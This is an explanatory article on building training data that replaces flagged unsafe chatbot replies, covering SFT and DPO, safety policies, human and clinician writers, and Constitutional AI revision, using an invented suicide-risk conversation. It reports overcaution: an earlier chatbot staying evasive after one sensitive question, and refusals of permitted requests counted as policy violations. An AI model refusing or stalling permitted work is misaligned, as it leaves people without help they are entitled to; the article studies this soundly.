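# Writing replacement responses for unsafe chatbot replies: human writers and model rewriting

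## How a flagged chatbot reply becomes a training example

A chatbot is a language model that a developer has trained to answer messages. It produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. A flagged reply is one that a user, a reviewer or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) has marked as possibly unsafe. The developer can then retrain the model on a replacement response, which is a better reply to the same conversation. A person may write the replacement, or a model may write it from instructions.

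In an invented example, a user in Łódź, Poland, has been talking to a chatbot in English about a long search for work. After a dozen messages, the user writes that they see no point in going on. The chatbot suggests splitting the day into 25-minute blocks and sending one application in each. This productivity tip is polite and on topic, and it would be a fair answer if the user meant going on with the applications, but a terrible one if they meant going on living.

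OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of planning or intent. Because these cases are so rare, a detector that catches a useful share of them also flags harmless messages, as OpenAI acknowledges. Similarly, a good test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Someone therefore has to decide whether the flagged reply broke a rule before anyone writes a replacement.

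### Cutting the conversation

The developer deletes the flagged reply and everything after it, so the conversation ends with the user's message. The replacement response then goes where the flagged reply was. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes work at OpenAI that used about 6,700 conversations ending with a user's message. Some ended with unsafe requests, and others with requests the model should fulfil.

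OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes making the same cut for testing. The company removed the old model's reply from recent conversations and had a new model write one in its place. It first removed account identifiers and identifiable information, and it used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. Privacy is an even greater concern for a developer who trains on flagged conversations, because these can include highly private discussions of suicide.

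The training example keeps everything before the cut. In the companion paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this fixed part may include several turns from both sides. In safety cases, the earlier turns can determine what a good answer is. OpenAI has noted, in describing its work on recognising risk from context, that warning signs may be spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk. In the invented case, the last message is in English and does not mention Poland, so a writer who saw only that message might well supply an American phone number.

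Failures tend to turn up in long conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A training set of short, tidy prompts would miss that kind of failure.

### Training on the replacement response alone

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that makes a model more likely to produce given example responses. Write $x$ for the conversation up to the cut and $y$ for the replacement response, which has $T$ tokens. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

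$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token of the response after the conversation and the response so far. Training averages this over many examples. A token that already has probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the pressure falls on words that the model would not have produced by itself.

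Developers also use this loss in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but here they count only some of the tokens. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that developers mask the prompt, which keeps the user's words as input but leaves them out of the loss, so the model does not learn to write users' messages. Some developers train on every chatbot turn in a conversation, and others only on the last. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on training language models, says to mask all the earlier turns if they are there only as context. His rule fits flagged conversations and matters more than usual there, because the earlier replies came from the model that gave the bad reply. Counting them would train the new model to repeat the replies that led up to the bad one, as well as to write the replacement.

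Minimizing this loss raises the probability the model gives to this exact text. The loss gives no credit for a different reply that would have served the user equally well. It also treats important and unimportant words alike, so if the response contains a wrong phone number, the model is trained to produce that number as well as the sympathy around it. The flagged reply, with its productivity tip, is not in the formula. It becomes less likely only because probabilities add up to one, so any probability the new response gains is lost by other responses.

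### Training on the pair

The flagged reply can also be used for training, by pairing it with the replacement response and marking the replacement as better. The two then form a preference pair. In a study by Mu and colleagues, annotators sampled four replies to each conversation, rated them from 1 to 7, and supplied an ideal reply, either copied from an existing one or written from scratch. The researchers used the ideal replies as SFT examples. They also treated them as 7s in comparisons that trained a reward model, a separate model that scores responses to guide later training.

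Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a loss that comes to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$y_w$ is the preferred response (the replacement) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the flagged reply). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely training has made a response. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller drift is enough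 to make the loss low.

The formula comes from rearranging a result from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older and more laborious method, which trains a model to earn high reward while staying close to the reference model. The best such model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the conversation. Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choice between two options, in which only the difference between two rewards matters. The extra term therefore cancels, and the language model's probabilities can be used in place of the reward.

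Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even when both responses become less likely. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, if training makes the replacement response ten times likelier and the productivity tip ten times less likely, the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49. It also falls to 0.49 if the replacement becomes ten times less likely and the tip a thousand times less likely.

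In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses and lowers the rejected one further, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The lost probability moves to other replies, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the training data, and Lambert says nobody knows quite how much this matters. This is a concern for safety repairs because a developer could train the productivity tip away and get a third reply that nobody has checked. One sensible precaution is to run SFT on the replacement responses before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues do something similar when they lack the model that produced their pairs, building the reference model by training on the preferred responses.

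A pair also trains the model on every difference between its two texts, including unintended ones. If the replacements are all five paragraphs long and the flagged replies are all one, the training also favors longer replies.

### What a safety policy contains

The safety policy, rather than the training, defines what a better reply is. It is the developer's written rules on which requests are unsafe and how the model should answer each kind. Mu and colleagues divide it into a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category a response type. One topic can include several categories. Under self-harm, for example, one category covers requests for a story in which a character dies by suicide, and the model should comply with these. Statements that the user wants to die and requests for methods are two separate categories, but both call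 for a careful, empathetic reply that does not help with the harm.

Mu and colleagues used three response types, which were comply, a brief "hard" refusal and a gentler "soft" refusal. A fourth type, the partial answer, has since become important. It gives general information and leaves out the operational detail. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) added it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* because a policy that can only answer or refuse depends entirely on guessing the user's intent. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suggestive.

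| Response type | What the reply does | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Helps fully | Summarise a historical event that involved hate speech (Mu and colleagues) |
| Decline briefly | Apologises in a few words and says no, without a lecture | Write a malware program (Mu and colleagues) |
| Decline with care | Acknowledges the person's state, offers support, gives no harmful help | Name the least painful way to die (Mu and colleagues) |
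| Answer in part | Gives a broad overview and withholds usable detail | Explain which strategies work best for car thieves (Yuan and colleagues) |

The distinctions between the types have been changing. Yuan and colleagues want even a refusal to come with a short reason and a constructive alternative where one exists. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that moves from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method, which steers a model's replies during generation, keeps the refusal and makes it more useful.

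Working policies also contain examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public document on model behaviour. The document combines hard rules, defaults that users can change, lists of considerations for grey areas, and short prompts that usually come with both a compliant reply and a violation. In one example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks for the phone number and email of Toronto's mayor. The compliant reply gives the office contacts, and refusing on privacy grounds counts as a violation, so a replacement response can break the policy by being too cautious. When the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the compliant reply declines and offers the office number again.

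For the user in Łódź, an equally invented policy might run to three lines:

- **Category:** the user says or implies that they may not want to live, even in words that also have a harmless reading.
- **Response type:** decline with care. Acknowledge the feeling, ask plainly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and give no methods and no self-improvement advice.
- **Contact:** name a crisis service that works in the user's country, or an international directory if no local service is known.

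The "decline" response type fits here because it governs the manner of the reply, though the word is odd when the user has asked for nothing. The contact line addresses a mistake that some annotators made in one of Mu and colleagues' experiments. They preferred replies with a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's rule in August 2025 was to send people in the US to the 988 line, people in the UK to Samaritans and everyone else to an international directory.

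Whoever writes the response must decide how long it should be, whether it should mention the job search, and what to do if the user really did mean the applications, because the three lines do not cover these points.

### Four ways to write the response, and how to compare them

In human writing, a person reads the conversation and the policy and writes the reply. In critique and revision, a model criticises a draft against a stated principle and then rewrites it. In context distillation, a model answers a prompt that includes extra instructions, and the developer trains it to give the same answer without them. In policy-conditioned generation, a model writes the reply with the relevant part of the safety policy in its prompt. The last two methods overlap, because a developer can put the detailed policy into the prompt and remove it before training, as Yuan and colleagues do.

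Each method would have to produce a reply to the user in Łódź. One test of that reply is quality, meaning whether a competent reader would think it a good answer to this person. Another is whether it follows policy, since a warm and sensible reply can still give the wrong country's hotline. The methods can also be compared on cost, which includes writing and checking the replies, and doing both again when the rules change.

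The fourth question, how the response will affect the model's behaviour in new situations, is the hardest because nobody can answer it by reading the response. As OpenAI acknowledges, a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Even harmless examples can change how safely a model behaves. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on tasks such as school mathematics and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data, then less common in later ones. The measurements had problems, however. Refusal and harmfulness scores were inconsistent with each other, and some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered the unsafe prompts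 with a single character, which the model grading the responses often marked as unsafe.

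## Responses written by people

Getting thousands of replacement responses from dozens of writers who all follow the same rules calls for entry tests, a shared style guide and editors who send work back. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of openly released language models, describes such a process in unusual detail.

### From hiring to an approved response

Meta gave prospective annotators four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the second, candidates answered 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions. In the third, they graded and ranked replies, and passed if they matched the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff judged whether each response was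 ready for use.

Much of this selection measured whether candidates agreed with Meta. A developer needs that agreement from people who will apply its policy. But because candidates who disagreed had already failed, later agreement among the annotators is weak evidence that the policy is right.

Other developers recruit people for their expertise. OpenAI draws on nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. The ideal writer for the user in Łódź would know both suicide prevention and Poland, which leaves far fewer candidates.

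The writers then get guidelines. Meta told its annotators to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks in what the user had asked for, and then add further information if they could. They were to put harmlessness before helpfulness when a prompt might lead to a harmful reply. Meta revised the guidelines as it found new risks. Guidelines this general still leave writers to choose nearly every word.

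People can write a response from scratch or start from a model's draft. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and telling the model what to change. Direct editing suited small corrections, but surgeons who disagreed with most of a draft usually deleted it and started again. Their edits also left awkward transitions, and nine of the directly edited answers had informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar and punctuation. Instructing the model avoided these problems, but the model sometimes changed the wrong thing, as when a surgeon asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second.

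Meta's content managers then reviewed the responses and approved only those that fitted the earlier conversation, followed the instructions in the prompt, had no writing errors and broke none of the rules. They fixed small faults themselves and sent back responses that needed major changes, with written feedback. Review has to be this strict because the model will learn the faults in the responses as well as their strengths.

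When reviewers disagree about whether to accept a response, a vote can settle it. A vote is less useful when two competent people would write different responses. If one clinician asks about suicide in the opening line and another wants to build up to it, combining their drafts would produce something worse than either. Somebody senior has to choose, and should then add the choice to the policy so that the next writer doesn't face it again. A surgeon in Sharma and colleagues' study described the same need in a hospital. Some surgeons would tell patients to come back the day after an operation and others the next week, but the hospital would want them all to give the same answer.

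### A human reply to the user in Łódź

In the invented case, the writer's first attempt might open by apologising for the productivity tip. A reviewer would strike that out. The training example no longer contains the tip, so the model would learn to apologise for something it hadn't said. A later version might read:

> That sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you told me. When you say you see no point in going on, do you mean with the applications, or are you thinking about ending your life? You can tell me either way. If you might act on thoughts like that, please call 112 now. There is also a crisis line in Poland, (name and number). If you'd find it easier to talk in English, we can look for somewhere that offers that. The job search can wait for today. Is there someone you could call, or sit with for a while?

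The writer leaves a placeholder for the crisis line's number, and the reviewer fills it in from an up-to-date list, because a number typed from memory could be wrong.

The question in the first paragraph covers both readings of the message. If the user only meant the applications, the question is slightly awkward. The sentence about English goes beyond the three-line policy, which requires a service that works in the user's country. This user has written a dozen messages in English, and someone who knows Poland might well wonder whether the person answering the phone would be comfortable speaking it.

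Careful reviewers could fairly disagree about the sentence "The job search can wait for today," and the policy cannot settle the point. One might find it kind, while another might think it presumptuous towards someone with rent to pay.

### Two early datasets

For the safety part of *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators wrote prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour and then wrote a safe response to each, rather than starting from flagged replies. They varied the topic, from theft to medical advice, and the method of attack, such as a false premise or a role-play. This let Meta control which topics and attacks the data covered, but invented attacks are probably a poor match for the long, rambling conversations in which real failures occur.

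Meta stopped collecting these safety examples after a few thousand. The model had quickly learned to write safe responses, and its own were often more detailed than the average annotator's. The company had seen a similar result with its general training data, where it stopped at 27,540 examples. Its researchers compared 180 human responses with the model's and found that the model's were often competitive. They had the annotators choose the better of two replies instead, and eventually collected over a million such comparisons.

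Meta gave two reasons for preferring comparisons. Even skilled annotators write very differently, so a model trained on their text also learns from the worst of it. Written examples also limit the model to the level of the best writers, whereas people can recognise better replies than they can write. Both reasons are plausible, but "more detailed" is a doubtful measure of quality when the user is in distress, and the check on 180 examples was a manual inspection rather than a controlled experiment. Meta also found that model performance differed markedly depending on which vendor supplied the data, so some of the problems may have come from particular vendors.

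Two years earlier, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, had collected human replies for the narrower purpose of getting a chatbot to respond gracefully when a user objects to something it has said. They took 7,049 short stretches of dialogue that ended in an unsafe message. One group of crowd workers (people paid for small tasks online) wrote objections, and another wrote polite replies that accepted the criticism. Three other workers checked each reply, and the researchers kept it if at least two judged it likely to make the conversation more civil. About three in ten replies failed, leaving 7,881 of 11,246. The checkers' agreement was 0.446 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is modest for a simple question about politeness.

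After training on these replies, a model with 2.7 billion parameters apologised in about 90% of its replies to objections, up from 19%. When raters were asked which reply was more likely to lead to a civil conversation, they chose the retrained model's over the original's 83% of the time and over the human-written one 58% of the time, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Raters found the retrained model about as engaging as the original in ordinary conversation.

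The retrained model also became repetitive. Five near-identical apologies made up over 80% of its replies to objections, while the phrase they shared, "I'm sorry, I", appeared in only 2% of the human replies. Ung and colleagues point out that a different method of picking words would have given more variety. The model also apologised when nobody had criticised it. In one test it said, correctly, that American women could not vote until 1920. When the user called that sexist, it apologised and promised to reflect. It did this even though the researchers had mixed in an equal weight of ordinary conversation to prevent it. The human writers had seen only conversations that called for an apology, so a model could not learn from their replies when an apology was out of place.

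*SaFeRDialogues* deals with the chatbot's message after it has made an unsafe remark. Ung and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbot would keep making the same unsafe remarks and apologising for them. A replacement response, by contrast, is meant to change the remark itself.

### OpenAI's clinicians

In 2025 more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners worked with OpenAI on how ChatGPT handles distress. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts. Others analysed or rated the model's replies, or advised on the general approach. OpenAI did not say how many responses the clinicians wrote.

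The update went live on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares it with the 15 August version. The company estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65 to 80% less common in recent use. Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found that the updated model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, an older model.

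| Topic | Fall in undesired replies in recent use, against the August version of GPT-5 | Fall as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% |

The table's columns use different older models and different conversations, so we can't conclude from them that the clinicians applied a stricter standard than OpenAI did in its own measurements.

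The clinicians gave a reply the same rating 71 to 77% of the time. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. If half the replies were undesired, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 74% agreement would be about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". Rating a reply as good or bad is easier than writing one, so the clinicians would presumably have disagreed more about what the ideal response should contain.

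None of these figures measures what the written responses contributed. Besides using those responses, OpenAI refined its guides to good and bad replies, retrained the model, expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. It credits the fall in the self-harm category to both the improved model and additional safeguards. To isolate the effect of the clinicians' writing, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, and it has published no such comparison. The October work shows that the changes together probably helped, but other developers can't use it to determine whether to hire clinicians as writers.

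### Experts and newer drafts

OpenAI tested physicians' writing more directly in May 2025 with HealthBench, which scores responses to health conversations against about 48,000 medical criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in tests from September 2024, physicians writing unaided scored lowest, while those who edited the models' answers could improve them. By April 2025, unedited answers from two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, were outscoring the physicians' answers. GPT-4.1 also did the scoring, which looks like a conflict of interest, although its judgements matched physicians' about as well as physicians matched one another.

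Models also outscored physicians in 2026 on a harder version of the test. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0. OpenAI built this test too, but about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to find the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations, which if anything should have put the models at a disadvantage.

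The other result is less favourable to human writers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate panel of physicians who compared 3,500 responses, some written by other physicians and some by models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model, above the physicians on every criterion. They also found that the model was less likely to miss warning signs, fail to ask for context or ignore local healthcare arrangements, even though people are supposed to have the advantage in local knowledge.

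Some of the gap may be due to length. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model. Doctors are used to being brief, and they will lose points for it under a scoring system that counts completeness. A developer could fix some of this by telling its writers how much to write.

In all these later comparisons, physicians worked without AI, so the results don't show developers whether a physician working from a strong draft produces a better answer than the draft alone. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing this. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited and instructed answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. But the surgeons who produced the answers changed only 24% of the drafts when editing directly and 35% when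 giving instructions. Much of the quality therefore came from GPT-4o, and the study did not score its drafts on their own. A test with a current model's draft and a user in crisis would be more useful than any of these studies, but nobody appears to have published one.

### What people add, and what they let through

The surgeons' corrections show the kind of knowledge a draft can lack. One patient asked whether the surgeon puts a needle in the eye. GPT-4o's draft answer was no, and a surgeon changed it to yes, for some steps. The model also gave a fasting time of six hours, which is right for a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local one and need to fast for only two. Surgeons also changed dollars to rupees and put in the name of the operation that Indian hospitals more commonly use. The prompt had not mentioned India, so one extra line might have prevented some of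 these errors, though probably not the one about the needle.

The surgeons left other advice uncorrected. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the draft's one week because it was "not completely wrong". This is understandable in a busy clinic, but in training data it means that a response credited to an expert may contain advice the expert wouldn't give.

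Edits can also make a text worse. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), researchers used a model to sort clinicians' changes to AI-written hospital summaries. In their instructions, they warned the model that some edits might introduce new errors, add unsupported information or change only the style. A developer who treats every human edit as an improvement would train on such edits too.

Asking questions has been another human strength. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' draft replies to patients with what clinicians wrote. Three small models, given little guidance, produced drafts that covered about a quarter of the clinicians' content, and most of each draft matched nothing the clinician had written. The drafts were especially weak at asking patients for more information, which is the one thing a reply to the user in Łódź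 has to do. A low match is not necessarily a fault, since a second clinician might also have answered differently. OpenAI's physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant better than their colleagues at seeking context, so this weakness may belong mostly to small models. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Timothy Burdick, who co-wrote the study, still thinks medicine is nowhere near taking clinicians out of the process.

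The better argument for people is that they notice when the rules don't cover a case. A writer unsure whether to use English or Polish can tell the policy's owner that the contact line needs another clause, which improves every later response. OpenAI seems to be using its experts more in this way. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes clinicians advising on when the system should keep a short note of earlier warning signs and how long the model should consider it. In OpenAI's general health work, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and their feedback becomes scoring criteria.

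Clinicians' personal judgement is more useful in setting the rules than in writing individual responses. If ten clinicians disagree about a rule, the developer can hear their arguments and pick one version, but if each follows their own rule in a hundred responses, the model is trained on a mixture that may go unnoticed until a user encounters it. For instance, a written rule about the user's country settles the US hotline problem from Mu and colleagues' comparison of human and rule-based safety data.

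### When the human writer is a chatbot

A developer who pays for human writing may receive text written with a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) had crowd workers summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder by measures such as blocking copy and paste, cut that by about half. However, the summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords. The AI-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another, so a developer who enforces a ban may get more varied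 but worse writing.

Chatbots have since become much better and far more common, but the evidence on how annotators use them is patchy. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen model-written responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that many of the less experienced researchers had missed them. Nine of the 155 respondents had themselves used AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admitted using a model to answer open-ended questions.

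Researchers usually spotted AI-assisted responses by their familiar AI style or because the work was done suspiciously quickly. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human responses from assisted ones. Six of the 44 researchers who found assisted responses kept some of them without special treatment.

These figures come from crowd workers, mostly on tasks with little at stake. A clinician whose replies go to a named reviewer has more reason to be careful, but also has access to a better chatbot than anyone had in 2023. If a safety writer secretly uses one, the developer receives text labeled as human work that came from an unknown model, possibly one that was never given the policy. If the writer pastes in the conversation from Łódź, a user's account of not wanting to live also goes to another company. It would be safer for the developer to offer a draft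 inside its own system and record what the writer changes.

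## Responses revised by a model after criticising its own draft

A model can also do the editing, by criticising and revising its own drafts. People then don't have to write or edit individual replies, but they still have to write the principles the model uses to judge its drafts.

The best-known version comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses a list of principles, called a constitution, in two stages of training. In the supervised stage, a model critiques and revises its own drafts to produce replacement responses. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a model chooses between pairs of replies according to the principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model.

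### The procedure

Anthropic started with a model that it had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The supervised stage then went as follows:

1. Give the model a conversation that ends with a message meant to provoke a harmful reply, and sample a reply.
2. Draw one of 16 principles at random. Each has an instruction for the critique and another for the revision.
3. Add the critique instruction to the conversation and sample a critique.
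4. Add the revision instruction and sample a new reply.
5. Put the new reply in place of the old one, drop the critique, and return to step 2. Anthropic did four rounds.
6. Fine-tune a model on the original conversation followed by the revised reply.

If $M$ is the model, $x$ the conversation, $y_0$ the first reply and $p_k$ the principle drawn in round $k$, each round samples

$$c_k \sim M(\,\cdot \mid x, y_{k-1}, p_k^{\text{critique}}), \qquad y_k \sim M(\,\cdot \mid x, y_{k-1}, c_k, p_k^{\text{revise}})$$

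The training example is $(x, y_k)$. It leaves out the critique $c_k$, so the trained model learns to give the revised reply straight away.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When asked how its reply was harmful, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then revises the reply to advise against the idea and warn of legal trouble. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

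A developer who is repairing flagged replies can skip step 1, because the flagged reply is already a draft.

### The productivity tip, revised

Anthropic's general instruction might not help the user in Łódź. The model is meant to look for content that is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. Advice to split the day into 25-minute blocks doesn't look like any of these, and is dangerous only because of what the user may have meant.

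A principle taken from the three-line policy would probably work better. It could tell the model to check whether any message might mean that the user does not want to live, and whether the reply responds to that possibility. The model might then write this critique:

> The user sees no point in going on, which could refer to the applications or to suicide. The reply addresses only the first meaning, offering a planning technique. It doesn't ask what the user meant or offer any help available in Poland.

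The revision instruction would ask for a reply that follows the policy, with a blank where the contact details go. The result might be:

> I'm sorry my last suggestion missed how you're feeling. When you say there's no point in going on, are you having thoughts of suicide? If so, you don't have to face this alone. You can call (Polish crisis service, number) at any time, or 112 if you're in immediate danger. Would you like to tell me more about today?

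This is far better than the tip, and a hurried reviewer might approve it. But it opens with the apology that a reviewer cut from the human writer's first attempt, a mistake the model is likely to make because the tip is in its prompt. "At any time" is a guess about the service's opening hours. "You don't have to face this alone" is fine once, but a model that revises 10,000 conversations may well write it in most of them.

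A second round might remove the apology, or keep it and add another paragraph of warnings, depending on which principle comes up.

### What Anthropic found in 2022

Anthropic used 42,496 prompts written by people trying to provoke the model and another 140,335 generated by a model. Four revisions for each prompt produced about 731,000 replies, whereas Meta's annotators wrote a few thousand safety responses for *Llama 2*. Anthropic trained on the revisions from all four rounds and added about 271,000 replies to ordinary requests to keep the new model useful.

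Bai and colleagues scored the replies from each round of revision with reward models trained on people's choices. Harmlessness rose with every round and helpfulness fell. The fall in helpfulness is less of a concern here because the prompts were attempts to get harmful replies, and a good reply to someone planning a theft should give less help with it.

When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made minor improvements. They also warn that their scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions fall. One round of revision followed by a check against the policy would probably serve most developers better than four rounds without a check.

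The critiques may not have mattered much. When the researchers skipped them and asked for a revision directly, small models' replies were somewhat more harmful, but large models did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were usually still an improvement. Presumably the model could identify a harmful request, such as one for help with hacking, without a written critique.

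Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. This is a weak reason if the revision is much the same without them. The researchers also suggest, without testing it separately, that critiques could help models notice subtler harms. That seems more promising for a case like the one in Łódź, where the hard part is noticing the second meaning.

The number of principles did not clearly affect harmlessness. Anthropic used 16 because that made the revisions more varied, which helped in the later reinforcement learning.

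Crowd workers then compared the trained models in conversation. The model trained on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one that Anthropic had trained with human feedback about harm. It became less harmful than that model only after the reinforcement learning stage. The earlier comparison is a little unfair to the revisions, since the human-feedback model had already been through reinforcement learning. Still, much of Constitutional AI's success came from reinforcement learning, and a developer who copies only the revision stage can expect a smaller reduction in harm.

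### Declining without being evasive

Anthropic's earlier chatbot often answered sensitive questions with lines such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Crowd workers caused this by rewarding evasive replies for being harmless, even though they were unhelpful.

Constitutional AI was designed to produce a model that still declines to help with harmful requests but engages with the person and explains its objection. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision advises against stealing and suggests food banks and assistance programmes if the user can't afford groceries. The researchers found that revised replies were rarely evasive.

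Anthropic told the crowd workers comparing replies to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers whose choices had trained the older model had received no such instruction. The change makes sense as policy, but some of the new model's advantage came from the change in how replies were judged.

Explaining an objection to a request is different from answering part of it. If a user asks which strategies work best for car thieves, one model may write a polite paragraph about why theft is wrong, while another gives a useful overview of car security. Neither reply is evasive, but only the second helps a user who is worried about their car.

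### Small open models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried Anthropic's approach on a smaller model, Meta's open Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters compared with 52 billion for Anthropic's main model. Llama criticised and revised its own answers to harmful questions, and Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the revised conversations. Zhang then sampled two new replies to each question, had GPT-4o choose the less harmful one, and used 5,000 of the resulting pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

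| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness, first answer (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness, follow-up answer (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The final model was safer, although it still failed on two in five harmful requests. It was also less helpful, mostly in its follow-up answers. That is a bad sign for a method meant to repair long conversations, although a two-turn test is weak evidence about much longer ones. Zhang tested the model only after DPO, so the figures don't show how much of either change came from the revisions.

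Some of the model's answers also ended by repeatedly wishing the user a great day, with a smiley, and offering further help. Zhang attributed this to repeated emojis in the revised replies. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would have required training the model again without the emojis to see whether the repetition stopped.

A later Stanford course project, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, did the first half of this. Zhang had GPT-4o-mini clean about 22,000 replies, first the revisions and later the replies used for DPO, by removing repeated sentences, emojis and unfinished endings. Zhang told it not to add facts or make any reply more or less willing to help. This limit is sensible because a cleaner that softened refusals would be rewriting the policy. The model also removed "stray non-English characters",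 which could garble a place name such as Łódź in a reply that names a crisis service there.

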